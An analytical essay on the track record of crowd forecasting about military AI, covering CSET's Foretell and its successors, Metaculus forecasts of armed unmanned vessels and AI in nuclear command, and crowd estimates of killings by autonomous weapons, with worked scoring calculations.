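The forecasts of 1964 and the 1990s took decades to check, but people who make many six-month forecasts can build up a record within a few years. In June 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, launched Foretell, a website where volunteers gave probabilities for events in technology and security. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) describes it as a pilot project to connect near-term events with the larger questions that concern policymakers.

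### Three programmes in six years

Foretell became part of a larger programme, INFER, in January 2022, according to CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*. A security research laboratory at the University of Maryland ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, which built the platform. Open Philanthropy provided seed money, and the founders hoped to expand to classified government sites (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). RAND took over the programme in February 2024 and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

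The programme has since ended, and RAND has replaced the platform with a read-only archive. RAND's notice there gives no date or reason for the closure. Staff were still resolving questions on 1 July 2026, so the programme ended on or after that date. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts. RAND counts 409 published questions, of which 298 received scores.

The platform closed before some of its questions could be resolved. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* lists one on whether Russia would invade a Baltic state before April 2027, which nobody can now score on the platform. A question about the 2030s would have needed an administrator for several times as long as any of the three programmes lasted.

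### Breaking a large question into short ones

Crowd forecasting had a good record on short-term questions before Foretell began. From 2010 to 2014, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament on geopolitical events between a month and a year away. The Good Judgment Project, a team that pooled the forecasts of a large and varied group, won every year. But policymakers usually want answers to questions that are too broad to score, such as whether China and the United States are heading for confrontation.

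CSET replaced the broad question with several narrow ones. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) began with three scenarios for 2025, which differed in the tension between the United States and China and in the fortunes of the AI industry. For each scenario, they listed early signs that the world was moving toward it and chose statistics to track those signs. The crowd forecast the statistics, and the team compared each forecast with a projection of the historical trend, treating the gap as evidence for or against a scenario. Two scenarios came out as most likely, both with rising tension and more Pentagon investment in AI research.

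The crowd never gives a probability for the broad question, so analysts have to judge what each short-term forecast implies about it. Two experts who agree on every statistic can still disagree about the conclusion. CSET's next study measured disagreement about the statistics separately from disagreement about what they imply.

### The Pentagon and Silicon Valley in 2021

Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, applied the method to relations between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley over the next five years. The Pentagon wanted commercial technology and the people who make it, but Google employees had protested in 2018 against their company's work for the military. Page defined a better relationship as one with more technology, information and talent flowing between the two sides.

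CSET interviewed 17 people from the Pentagon, industry and universities. It asked them to imagine that relations had turned out better or worse than they expected, and to give the most likely reasons. Participants in the interviews and the later survey included current or former staff of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

From the answers, Page chose two outcome measures: contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies, and the Pentagon's access to people with technical skills. He also identified six factors that might affect the relationship:

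- Chinese military aggression
- Chinese technological capability
- the strength of the US technology sector
- political polarisation in the United States
- American distrust of the military and government
- protests in Silicon Valley

None of these can be forecast directly, so CSET selected 19 events and statistics to represent them, 14 for the factors and 5 for the outcomes. Four of the 19 represented Chinese military aggression, including whether Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea within six months.

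Seventeen people answered the survey. Ten expected relations to improve, five expected no change and two expected them to get worse. Page compared the ten optimists with the other seven, and both groups with the Foretell crowd. By 4 November 2021, 382 people had made more than 2,700 forecasts on the 19 questions.

| Question | Ten optimists | Other seven | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| US acknowledges a lethal attack by an autonomous drone within a year | 7% | 16% | 17% |
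| Employees of a large technology company protest against its Pentagon work within a year | 38% | 56% | 25% |
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Yearly revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Yearly Pentagon contracts of the same five companies, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

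The gap between the two groups of experts was statistically significant for the last three questions in the table, and the crowd agreed with the seven on all three. On other questions the crowd was more optimistic than either group. For example, it expected fewer protests, and it expected the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, to complete about 20 handovers to military users in 2023, while the experts expected about 15.

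Seventeen people are a small sample for 19 comparisons. Even if the two groups held identical views, about one comparison in twenty would pass the usual significance test by chance. Three significant differences are more than chance would normally produce, but any one of them could still be due to chance.

The experts mostly agreed about what the factors would do. Of the 17, 14 thought that more Chinese aggression would bring the Pentagon and Silicon Valley closer, and 13 thought that more protests would drive them apart. They disagreed about the effect of a stronger US technology sector. Four of the ten optimists thought it would improve relations, and none of the other seven did. A forecast of company revenues cannot settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the revenues would lead to.

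Page recommends that experts whose forecasts are outliers move towards the crowd, especially if they were unsure to begin with. But CSET surveyed the experts only once, so the study cannot show whether any of them moved. The Delphi panels of 1964, by contrast, recorded how answers changed after feedback.

Two of the three significant disagreements can now be compared with events. The five companies' quarterly reports add up to about 1.7 trillion dollars for the year to June 2024, far less than any group had forecast. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 61 per cent of Americans had high confidence in the military, leaving well over a third with low confidence, more than any group had forecast. The crowd and the seven were closer than the optimists both times. A reader who sided with the crowd would have chosen the more accurate group of experts, but the crowd's own forecasts were still far from the actual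 results.

### The question on acknowledged drone attacks

CSET included the question about autonomous drones because many interviewees thought that an attack by one would increase distrust of the military. Under the rules in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021), the drone had to be able to select and attack targets without human intervention, which is how the International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon. It also had to operate autonomously during the attack, so an attack under manual control would not count. Someone with the authority to speak on the matter had to confirm the attack, so one that stayed secret would count as "no". The alleged use of a Kargu-2 in Libya, which the question's background mentions, could not count because the United States was not involved.

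The question had a rolling format, in which each forecast covered the four quarters after the current one. A forecast made on 15 November 2021 covered January to December 2022, and one made in early January 2022 covered April 2022 to March 2023. Foretell's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021) recommends this format for risks that are always present, such as a shooting conflict in the South China Sea. If people keep forecasting, the format produces a new estimate of the yearly rate every quarter, and the estimates show whether the risk is growing.

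The drone question did not last long enough for that. It opened on 24 August 2021 and closed on 29 January 2022. An administrator voided it, so it has no official outcome. Its page gives no reason, although Foretell became part of INFER in January 2022.

The crowd's figure of 17 per cent comes from 184 forecasts and dates from 4 November 2021, though the summary table in Page gives 16 per cent. The experts' average was 10 per cent. Several forecasters based their estimates partly on the argument that Russia or China might use such a weapon first and the United States would then respond in kind.

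The crowd's forecast of 17 per cent in early November is the only usable figure, and no series of quarterly estimates exists. Other pages on the same site show the crowd's probability as 0 per cent for the month-long scoring periods of August to September, September to October and November to December 2021, but these zeros are probably not forecasts. The periods match the starting time of a duplicate of the question, which the administrators suspended, and the software probably displays zero when nobody has entered a forecast. The crowd is also unlikely to have been at exactly zero in late October, at 17 per cent in early November and at zero again in late December.

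The United States did not publicly acknowledge such an attack in 2022. The optimists had put the chance of an acknowledgement at 7 per cent and the other experts at 16 per cent, so both groups had expected this outcome, with probabilities of 93 and 84 per cent. The result therefore favours the optimists only slightly, by 93 to 84.

### From a one-year chance to a ten-year chance

An event can be unlikely in the next year but likely within the next decade. If its yearly probability stays constant at r, the chance of ten years passing without it is (1 − r)¹⁰, so the chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰.

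| Chance within one year | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 4% | 18% | 34% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 17% | 61% | 84% |

The yearly rate for a new technology is more likely to rise than to stay constant. Suppose it is 1 per cent in the first year and grows by two percentage points a year, to 19 per cent in the tenth. The ten-year chance is then 66 per cent, and the cumulative chance passes 50 per cent just after the eighth year. A forecaster who holds this view would, without contradiction, answer "almost certainly not" when asked about the next year and give a median about eight years away when asked for a date.

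Compounding can also mislead in the other direction, because a crowd's 17 per cent is an average. Suppose half the crowd believes the yearly rate is 2 per cent and the other half believes it is 32 per cent. Over ten years, the first half expects an 18 per cent chance and the second a 98 per cent chance, which average to 58 per cent. Compounding the pooled 17 per cent gives 84 per cent, which is too high because it ignores that each year without the event is evidence for the lower rate. Compounding each person's forecast before pooling them avoids this error.

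Even if all forecasters were certain of the same yearly rate, the range of possible dates would be wide. At a constant 17 per cent a year from January 2022, P10 falls in July 2022, the median in September 2025 and P90 in May 2034, almost twelve years after P10. Part of the width of a date forecast can therefore come from the chance timing of an event, and better information about the weapon or more agreement among experts would not remove that part unless it changed the rate.

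### Other questions on military AI

One of Foretell's early questions was how much the Pentagon would spend on AI research contracts in the second half of 2020. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020), 83 people made 109 forecasts. Their final probabilities were 3 per cent for less than 200 million dollars, 7 per cent for 200 to 300 million, 22 per cent for 300 to 400 million, 35 per cent for 400 to 500 million and 33 per cent for more. The actual figure was between 400 and 500 million, so the crowd had given the correct band the highest probability, by 2 percentage points. Its logarithmic score was −1.05, compared with −1.61 for a forecast of 20 per cent for each of the five bands.

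Questions about spending are convenient because they can be resolved with a commercial database. But spending is only an input to military AI, and a research budget can grow without any weapon reaching a unit.

A much later question asked about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and telephone networks. It opened in December 2025, a month after Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) sets three conditions for a "yes" before 1 July 2026:

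- Credible reports had to describe a substantial use of AI in the attack.
- A government, a major security company or a similar body had to link the attackers to a state.
- The attack had to disrupt infrastructure in one of the 19 countries of the G20, for example by interrupting a service for at least two hours.

Espionage alone did not count, so the campaign that Anthropic disclosed would not have qualified. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. The crowd's final probability was 4 per cent, and the question resolved as "no".

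That 4 per cent should not go into the formula for ten years. RAND's archive shows the last probability before a question closed, when hardly any time was left for a new attack. The remaining doubt may have been about whether an earlier attack met the conditions. Estimating a yearly rate would require the crowd's probability from December 2025, when the question still had six months to run.

The "No" outcome also means only that no attack was publicly known to meet all three conditions. A state could have used AI to damage a power grid without investigators noticing the AI, or investigators could have noticed it but been unable to name the state.

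### Accuracy and use by government

CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* compares the crowd's forecasts with projections of past trends on 16 resolved questions about statistics. On a standardised scale, the crowd's average error was 0.34 and the projections' was 0.56. The crowd beat the projection on only half the questions, so its lower average error must come partly from winning by larger margins. Two of its misses concerned facial recognition. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative page on the same analysis, the crowd expected funding for facial recognition companies and media controversy about the technology to follow past trends, but both fell sharply.

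This is a better test than the one available for the forecasts of the 1990s because it includes a baseline. But it covers only sixteen questions, which concerned trends over months. A crowd's ability to predict a change in company funding gives little reason to trust its dates for weapons in the 2040s.

Later accuracy reports mostly compared forecasters with one another. In 2024 the programme had 50 "Pro Forecasters", chosen for their past performance. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) reports that they consistently beat the rest of the crowd. The comparison used a relative Brier score, which shows who did better on the same questions but does not test calibration. Researchers could still test calibration across all 298 scored questions, because the archive preserves their outcomes and the movement of the crowd's forecasts.

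The programmes' work reached people in government. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) describes workshops in which experts from inside and outside the US intelligence and defence sectors broke down questions about Iran's nuclear capability and its influence on armed groups. INFER also sent analysts regular reports, including warning signals for disruptions to semiconductor supply. It asked both its own forecasters and attendees at a Pentagon-funded seminar several questions about AI and misinformation, and the two groups' forecasts of the immediate risks differed strikingly.

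Under RAND, an unnamed US government client commissioned forecasts on security problems, including China's AI technology and hostile action in the South China Sea. RAND researchers compared the crowd's forecasts of China's progress in chip-making equipment with forecasts by RAND analysts, to inform US policy proposals.

These accounts come from the organisations that ran the programmes. They describe requests, workshops and reports but name no decision that a forecast changed. Page wrote in 2021 that policymakers did not yet use crowd forecasting regularly. In May 2026, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro were still explaining to intelligence analysts how forecasting could fit alongside the methods they already used, such as scenario planning. Their paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, appeared less than two months before the attack question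 closed.

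## The 2022 forecasts of armed unmanned ships and AI in nuclear command

Most questions on Foretell and INFER were about events only months away. In September 2022, Metaculus and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, published forecasts of events about five years away. Two of these forecasts, about armed unmanned ships, can now be scored, at least partly. On two other questions, about AI in nuclear command, the forecasters gave probabilities that seem to contradict their own reasoning.

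### How IST and Metaculus set up the project

The project extended earlier work by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) on AI safety and nuclear confidence-building measures, according to the institute's *IST to Partner with Metaculus on Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022). Confidence-building measures are diplomatic steps that reduce uncertainty between states and so make unwanted escalation less likely. IST wanted to know which might work between the United States and China.

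*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) explains how the partners wrote the questions. IST first imagined worst-case scenarios and worked out which trends would have to combine to produce them. IST and Metaculus then wrote questions about each trend, and specialists in nuclear weapons and policy advised the forecasters. The questions fell into three groups: AI in nuclear forces, tension between the two countries, and the use of nuclear weapons.

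The forecasts came from Metaculus' Pro Forecasters, whom the company hires for such projects from the top 2 per cent of forecasters on its platform. For public questions, Metaculus usually recommended a pooled forecast that gives more weight to people with accurate records. For the Pros, it reported the plain median because it had strong evidence that each of them was well calibrated. That evidence could only come from questions that had already resolved, and accuracy on those may be a poor guide to accuracy on questions about secret weapons.

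Pooling forecasts by taking the median also affects the width of the range. Suppose a third expert, C, joins A and B from the earlier example, with a median of 2035 and a middle half from 2033 to 2037. The three experts' 25th percentiles are 2029, 2033 and 2038, so the pooled 25th percentile is 2033, which is C's. The pooled median and 75th percentile are also C's, so the pooled middle half spans four years. Averaging the three experts' probabilities instead would give a middle half of about eight years. The width of a median forecast therefore mostly reflects how unsure a typical member of the group is, and it can hide strong disagreement between members.

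### The dates for armed unmanned vessels

The Pros estimated when each country would field an unmanned naval vehicle with offensive weapons, outside tests and exercises. A deployment counted only if credible public reports confirmed it. Remotely operated vessels counted as well as autonomous ones, so these are not forecasts of autonomous weapons. Wehsener and colleagues included the subject because they thought such vessels might signal greater openness to AI in other forces and raise tension between the two countries.

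| | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by | Chance of a date after January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2024 | September 2025 | November 2027 | under 25% |
| China | October 2024 | May 2026 | later than January 2028 | 29% |

The questions' range ended in January 2028. The 75th percentile of the forecast for China falls after that, so the middle half of the forecast has no published end date.

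The forecasters did not expect technology to be the obstacle. They pointed to Israel's Protector, an unmanned boat in service since 2005 that can carry a remote-controlled gun, and to reports that Russia was developing an autonomous nuclear torpedo, Poseidon. They forecast a slightly later arrival for China because its military had historically been slower than the US military to develop and adopt technology.

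### What the United States had fielded by December 2026

On 26 March 2026 the Pentagon said it was using unmanned speedboats for patrols in its war with Iran. Jeans (2026), in *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*, reported that Washington had never before confirmed using such vessels in an active conflict, and that the Navy's efforts to build a fleet of them had suffered several setbacks. The boats had spent more than 450 hours under way. According to GDN Online's *America deploys uncrewed drone boats for patrols*, they could also make one-way attacks by carrying explosives into a target, but there was no sign that they had done so.

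The first confirmed attack came on 12 July 2026, when three boats of another type, the Corsair, struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas. The next day CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, released a video of the attack, *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026). Its caption describes the attack as the first American use of sea drones in combat.

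An armed boat may have been in operational use before July. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) quotes a military spokesman who said that a Navy task force had begun fielding Corsairs in the region in late March, but he did not say whether they carried weapons then. The first publicised mission outside testing, in June, was the rescue of two soldiers whose helicopter had crashed. The July strike is therefore the earliest clear public evidence of an armed boat in operational use.

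The fairest reading is that the United States met the criteria on 12 July 2026, although a boat that destroys itself could be classed as a munition, like a torpedo, rather than an armed vessel. If every torpedo counted as an unmanned vehicle with offensive weapons, the event would have happened long before 2022. But the forecasters used Poseidon, which also destroys itself when it attacks, as evidence about weapons on unmanned vessels, so their category was evidently wide enough to include a 24-foot boat with a range of over 1,000 nautical miles.

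Altman (2026), in *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time*, describes the task force involved as a testbed for unmanned systems and AI, but the attack was on an enemy base in wartime, so it was not a test. Altman also writes that Houthi rebels in Yemen hit a Saudi frigate with an explosive boat in January 2017, and finds it notable that the United States did not use such boats at the start of the war, when targets were plentiful. The Pros' view that technology would not be the limiting factor seems to have been right.

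In October 2026 the US Navy confirmed that a midsize unmanned vessel had sailed with an aircraft carrier's strike group, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, reports that the acting Navy Secretary announced the deployment at an army conference. The deployment came three months after the strike, so it can't make the date of the first armed vessel any earlier.

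### The disputed case of China

China has displayed many unmanned vessels, but it is harder to show that it has fielded an armed one, because a ship can be exhibited or produced without being fielded. In November 2024 a state shipbuilder exhibited the JARI-USV-A, a 58-metre unmanned warship designed for autonomous surface combat, at an air show (DefenseMirror, *China's 500-Tonne Unmanned Combat Vessel Debuts at Airshow China*, 2024). *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) lists a JARI vessel among the systems China has produced.

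The best candidates are minehunters. Sutton (2026), in *Chinese Mine Warfare Surface Drone (USV)*, describes two types of unmanned boat that the Chinese navy uses for mine warfare. One appeared in a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Observers have seen the other on exercise alongside an older unmanned minesweeper, which it will probably replace. Both have a remote weapon station, a gun that an operator controls from a distance, and a cockpit so that a crew can sail them when needed.

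A generous grader could say that China met the criteria by September 2025, since a navy that shows a type of boat in a national parade may well have it in service, and a gun can be used to attack. Defence Blog's *China displays new unmanned warships* also reports that the unmanned vessels on parade were designed to support crewed ships with offensive action when required.

A strict grader would reply that a parade is a display, like the exercises that the criteria exclude. The gun on a minehunter is also more likely to be there to protect the boat than to attack other ships. The strict reading is better supported, because the criteria require credible reports of fielding, and a generous grader has to infer that fielding took place.

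Underwater vehicles could still change the answer. Sullivan (2026), in *Uncrewed and Undersea*, counts at least five models of very large underwater drone that the Chinese navy "has operationalized or is actively developing". If one of those already in operation carries weapons, China met the criteria on an unknown date. But the count combines vehicles in service with those in development, so it doesn't establish that China met the criteria.

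Private companies are developing vessels too. Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Insights From Ukraine's Asymmetric USV Operations* reports that Zhuhai Yunzhou launched a new unmanned vessel in September 2025, and that Chinese military experts want to combine such boats with drones, underwater vehicles and crewed ships. These are signs of intent, but on the public evidence up to December 2026, China had not met the criteria.

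### Scoring the two forecasts

The continuous ranked probability score suits these forecasts because it accounts for distance from the true date. The forecast curves are unknown between the published percentiles, so the calculation below joins the points with straight lines, starting from zero probability at the beginning of September 2022.

The American curve passes through 25 per cent in May 2024 and 50 per cent in September 2025, and it had reached 60 per cent by the day of the strike. Until that day the correct value was 0, so each month added the square of the forecast probability to the score. A month at 25 per cent added about 0.06, and a month at 60 per cent added 0.36. All the months before the strike added 5.9 in total. From the strike to the end of the range in January 2028, the correct value is 1, and the squared gaps between the curve and 1 add another 1.8. The Pros' score is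 therefore 7.7 months, and lower is better. A forecaster who had assigned all the probability to September 2025 would have scored 10.4 months, so the width of the Pros' range improved their score.

The table compares the Pros' forecasts with a flat curve, like Metaculus' baseline, that leaves 5 per cent of the probability for later dates. Where the event has not happened yet, the lower figure applies if it happens at once, and the higher one if it does not happen before January 2028.

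| Reading of the evidence | Pros' score (months) | Flat curve's score (months) |
|---|---|---|
| United States: strike of July 2026 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| United States: armed Corsairs in service from late March 2026 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| United States: one-way boats do not count | 8.9 to 14.2 | 10.1 to 19.3 |
| China: armed minehunters by September 2025 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| China: nothing yet | 7.0 to 10.7 | 10.1 to 19.3 |

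For the United States, the Pros did about as well as the flat curve, which spreads probability evenly over the range and requires no knowledge of navies. The event came ten months after the Pros' median, well inside their middle half. The logarithmic score would still put them somewhat behind, because their curve gave the period around the strike a chance of about 12 per cent a year and the flat curve gave it 18. The flat curve benefited somewhat from the choice of range. It would have done badly if the event had come after 2028, to which the Pros gave over a fifth of their probability.

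How well the Pros did on China depends partly on whether a gun on a minehunter counts as an offensive weapon. If it does, the flat curve beats the Pros, and China comes ten months ahead of the United States instead of behind it. If it does not, and China has fielded nothing yet, the Pros will beat the flat curve whatever happens next, because they gave later dates much more weight. On 5 December 2026 their curve still left a 43 per cent chance that the event lay ahead.

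### Neural networks in nuclear command

In the questions on nuclear forces, the Pros estimated the chance that each country would integrate an artificial neural network, the type of software behind most modern AI, into its nuclear command, control and communications systems by 1 January 2028. Credible public reports available by 1 January 2038 would determine the answers.

The network had to be an essential component, although older systems could work beside it or check its results. It also had to plan or optimise a missile's trajectory, select, prioritise or optimise targets, or perform a listed signal-processing task, such as removing noise or resisting jamming. Use in war games did not count. A network that removes noise from a radio signal would therefore be enough for a "yes", even if people made every decision about launching weapons. Wehsener and colleagues report that the forecasters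 thought noise removal and trajectory planning were possible early uses.

The Pros put the probability at 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. Yet they thought China was the more likely of the two to integrate neural networks, because it had made AI a strategic priority and had fewer old systems in the way.

The criteria explain the contradiction. A "yes" requires two things, that a country integrates a network and that the public finds out, so its probability is a product:

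P(integration and disclosure) = P(integration) × P(disclosure, given integration)

One forecaster gave separate numbers for the two factors. The last column in the table follows from those numbers and shows what that forecaster should believe in 2038 if no credible report has appeared.

| | Integration by 2028 | Disclosure by 2038, given integration | Both | Integration, given no disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
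| United States | 60% | 35% | 21% | 49% |
| China | 70% | 15% | 10.5% | 66% |

This forecaster thought China more likely to integrate a network but less than half as likely to be found out if it did, so the chance of a disclosed integration was lower for China. The chance that China integrates a network secretly is 70 − 10.5 = 59.5 per cent, and the chance of no disclosure is 100 − 10.5 = 89.5 per cent. After ten years without a public report, the forecaster's belief that China had integrated a network should therefore fall only from 70 per cent to 59.5 / 89.5 = 66 per cent. The question would resolve as "no", although the forecaster would still think the true answer was probably "yes".

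The group's figures cannot be split in the same way. A joint probability of 15 per cent could mean that integration is almost certain and disclosure unlikely, or the reverse. It shows only that the chance of integration is at least 15 per cent, since a country cannot be correctly reported to have integrated a network without having done so. The median joint probability may also differ from the product of the separate medians. Suppose three forecasters give integration chances of 90, 50 and 10 per cent and disclosure chances of 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Their joint probabilities are 9, 25 and 9 per cent, so the median is 9 per cent, but multiplying the two separate medians gives 25 per cent.

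Public evidence since 2022 partly supports the forecasters' view of secrecy. Saalman's February 2026 survey finds that the United States publishes by far the most official material on AI in nuclear forces, with China "a distant second". *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both countries as opaque about the role of AI in nuclear command. These findings are compatible because a government can publish a lot about its nuclear forces without explaining which software processes a warning.

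Neither country had clearly met the criteria by December 2026. Saalman lists American uses of AI in diagnostics and maintenance, which are not among the functions in the question. For China, the list includes missile guidance, radars and early-warning platforms, which are closer to those functions. But much of the evidence comes from technical journals, media and industry reports, and "AI" is a broader term than "neural network". *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early-warning systems as semi-automated and treats how to integrate AI into nuclear command as an open question. Even a clear "no" at the start of 2028 would not settle the forecast, because reports could still appear until 2038.

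### Forecasts of an event and its disclosure

The same problem affects other forecasts in the project. The Pros gave an 8 per cent chance that China would carry out a nuclear test explosion by 2028. Wehsener and colleagues note that the forecasters generally believed the true chance was higher, but thought the public was unlikely to learn of a test. The forecasters gave a 27 per cent chance on a question about Chinese military action in contested territory. They argued at length over how to count a deadly clash with Indian troops in 2020, because public information did not establish whether Chinese forces had crossed the line between the two sides.

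The forecast dates for armed vessels also depend on disclosure. Some forecasters thought in 2022 that each country might already have fielded such a vessel without any public report. The median forecast for the United States, September 2025, was therefore for the first publicly known case, and the first actual case may be earlier. In this instance the US military had a reason to publicise its success, and it released the video within a day.

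Secrecy matters much less when the forecast is about a public act. In 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether the next US Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, would affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Forty-one people took part and gave it a 78 per cent chance (Metaculus, *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm*, 2021). The question resolved as "yes" on 27 October 2022, when anyone could read the document. The forecast was about what the government would write, so it is weak evidence about the software in its command systems.

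Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should be responsible for decisions about using nuclear weapons. Both countries could keep that promise and still use neural networks to plan trajectories or clean up signals.

A question about integration alone would be more useful to a defence planner, who has to prepare for secret systems as well as known ones. But nobody outside the two governments could reliably resolve it, so the forecasts could not be scored meaningfully. A compromise is to score the joint question and publish each forecaster's two factors, as Wehsener and colleagues did for one person. The factors would still be unchecked, but readers could see whether a low number reflected doubt about the technology or confidence that a government could keep it secret.

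The distinction matters especially for IST's original purpose because a confidence-building measure may itself require disclosure. If an agreement raised the chance that China would reveal a neural network in its command systems from 15 to 50 per cent, the joint forecast in the example would rise from 10.5 to 35 per cent. An official who saw only the joint forecast might conclude that China had become much more likely to automate its nuclear forces, when it had only become more open about them.

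## Crowd estimates of killings by autonomous weapons

Users of Metaculus and Manifold have also estimated the chance that autonomous weapons will kill people by a certain date. These yes/no forecasts have no range of dates, but people revise them for years. A change in the estimate can reflect news, less time before the deadline or a different set of forecasters.

Metaculus' *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* was about a single killing. On the same site, Wombat's *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict* covers the years up to 2035. The word "slaughterbots" comes from a 2017 short film in which tiny drones recognise their victims' faces and kill them. Another user, crule, asked about a ban on autonomous weapons in *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal*. On Manifold, *Will autonomous drone swarms kill over a thousand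 soldiers* runs until the war in Ukraine ends, and *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* closes at the end of 2026.

| Event | Forecasts over time | People |
|---|---|---|
| Assassination by an autonomous weapon by 2025 | 38% at closing; resolved "no" in January 2025 | 124 |
| "Slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035 | 68% (December 2024), 80% (October 2025), 75% (after April 2026) | 53, later 59 |
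| United States signs a ban before 2031 | 11% (December 2024), 5% (October 2025) | 46, later 48 |
| Drone swarms kill over 1,000 soldiers by the end of the war in Ukraine | 23% (September 2024), 42% (September 2025) | 13, later 16 |
| Generative AI carries out a lethal strike before 2027 | 11% (March 2026) | 5 |

### The assassination question and its outcome

The middle half of the 124 forecasters on the assassination question gave answers between 25 and 64 per cent. This range measures how far people disagreed about one probability, not about dates. In December 2024 the question had closed but had no result yet. It resolved as "no" the next month, according to *What happens when war gets automated?*, an article from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors.

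The median forecast of 38 per cent has a Brier score of 0.14, better than the baseline of 0.25. Forecasts at the 25th and 75th percentiles would score 0.06 and 0.41. One result cannot show whether 38 per cent was a good estimate. The figure probably dates from well before the deadline, since a crowd still forecasting in the last week of 2024 should have given a probability close to zero.

Founders Pledge calls the outcome "a close one" because slaughterbots are regularly used on the battlefields in Ukraine, but this gives the forecast too much credit. An assassination normally has a particular victim. Kramer (2026) explains in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that most AI drones in Ukraine have only steered themselves onto a target that a pilot had already chosen.

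Metaculus has resolved a few other questions on the subject. Anthony (2018) asked how many of the top 10 AI companies would pledge not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The forecast from 96 people was 6.23 companies, and the answer was 2. On *Will the AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"?*, 15 people gave a 17 per cent chance, and the society took no position. Only the forecast about companies was clearly wrong, and these questions are too few to test calibration.

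### How a forecast should move when nothing happens

Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability P of happening before a deadline, and has placed a part of this, q, on the coming year. If the year passes without the event or any relevant news, the forecast should become

(P − q) / (1 − q)

The formula subtracts q from the numerator because the event can no longer happen in that year, and from the denominator so that the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. The result can equal P if q was zero, but it can never be higher.

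The slaughterbots forecast stood at 68 per cent in December 2024, with ten years left. At a constant rate, that is a chance of about 11 per cent a year, or about 9 per cent for the ten months to October 2025. If the event had not happened by then, the forecast should have fallen to (0.68 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or 65 per cent.

Forecasters who started from the same figure but held other beliefs about the yearly rate would have moved by different amounts, though none of those considered here would have risen to 80 per cent. Someone who expects the rate to start at zero and rise steadily would have given the event less than a 1 per cent chance of happening in those ten months, and would still be at about 68 per cent. Someone unsure whether the rate is 3 or 30 per cent a year, and leaning slightly towards 30, would have dropped to 62 per cent, because a year without the event is evidence for the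 lower rate.

The passage of time could account for most of the later fall from 80 to 75 per cent. Founders Pledge reports the 75 per cent figure from some time after April 2026. At a constant rate, 80 per cent in October 2025 becomes 78 per cent by the end of April 2026 and 76 per cent by early December.

The passage of time explains less of the change in the forecast of a US ban. If the yearly chance of a ban had stayed constant, the forecast would have fallen from 11 per cent to just under 10 by October 2025, but Metaculus showed 5 per cent. Without further news, that 5 per cent would have fallen to about 4 by December 2026.

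Most of the news since then has been unfavourable to a ban. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a non-binding framework for regulating autonomous weapons (OECD, *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). In November, nearly 100 countries supported binding rules at talks in Geneva, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The talks can continue until 2028 but need not end in a treaty (The Jerusalem Post, *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*). Even if negotiators agreed on a ban in 2028, the United States would have to reverse its position and sign within about two years. A forecast made now should probably be below 4 per cent.

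### News, new forecasters or noise

The number of people forecasting on Metaculus' slaughterbots question rose from 53 to 59 between December 2024 and October 2025. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so if all 59 forecasts still stood, the newest six would carry 37 per cent of the total weight.

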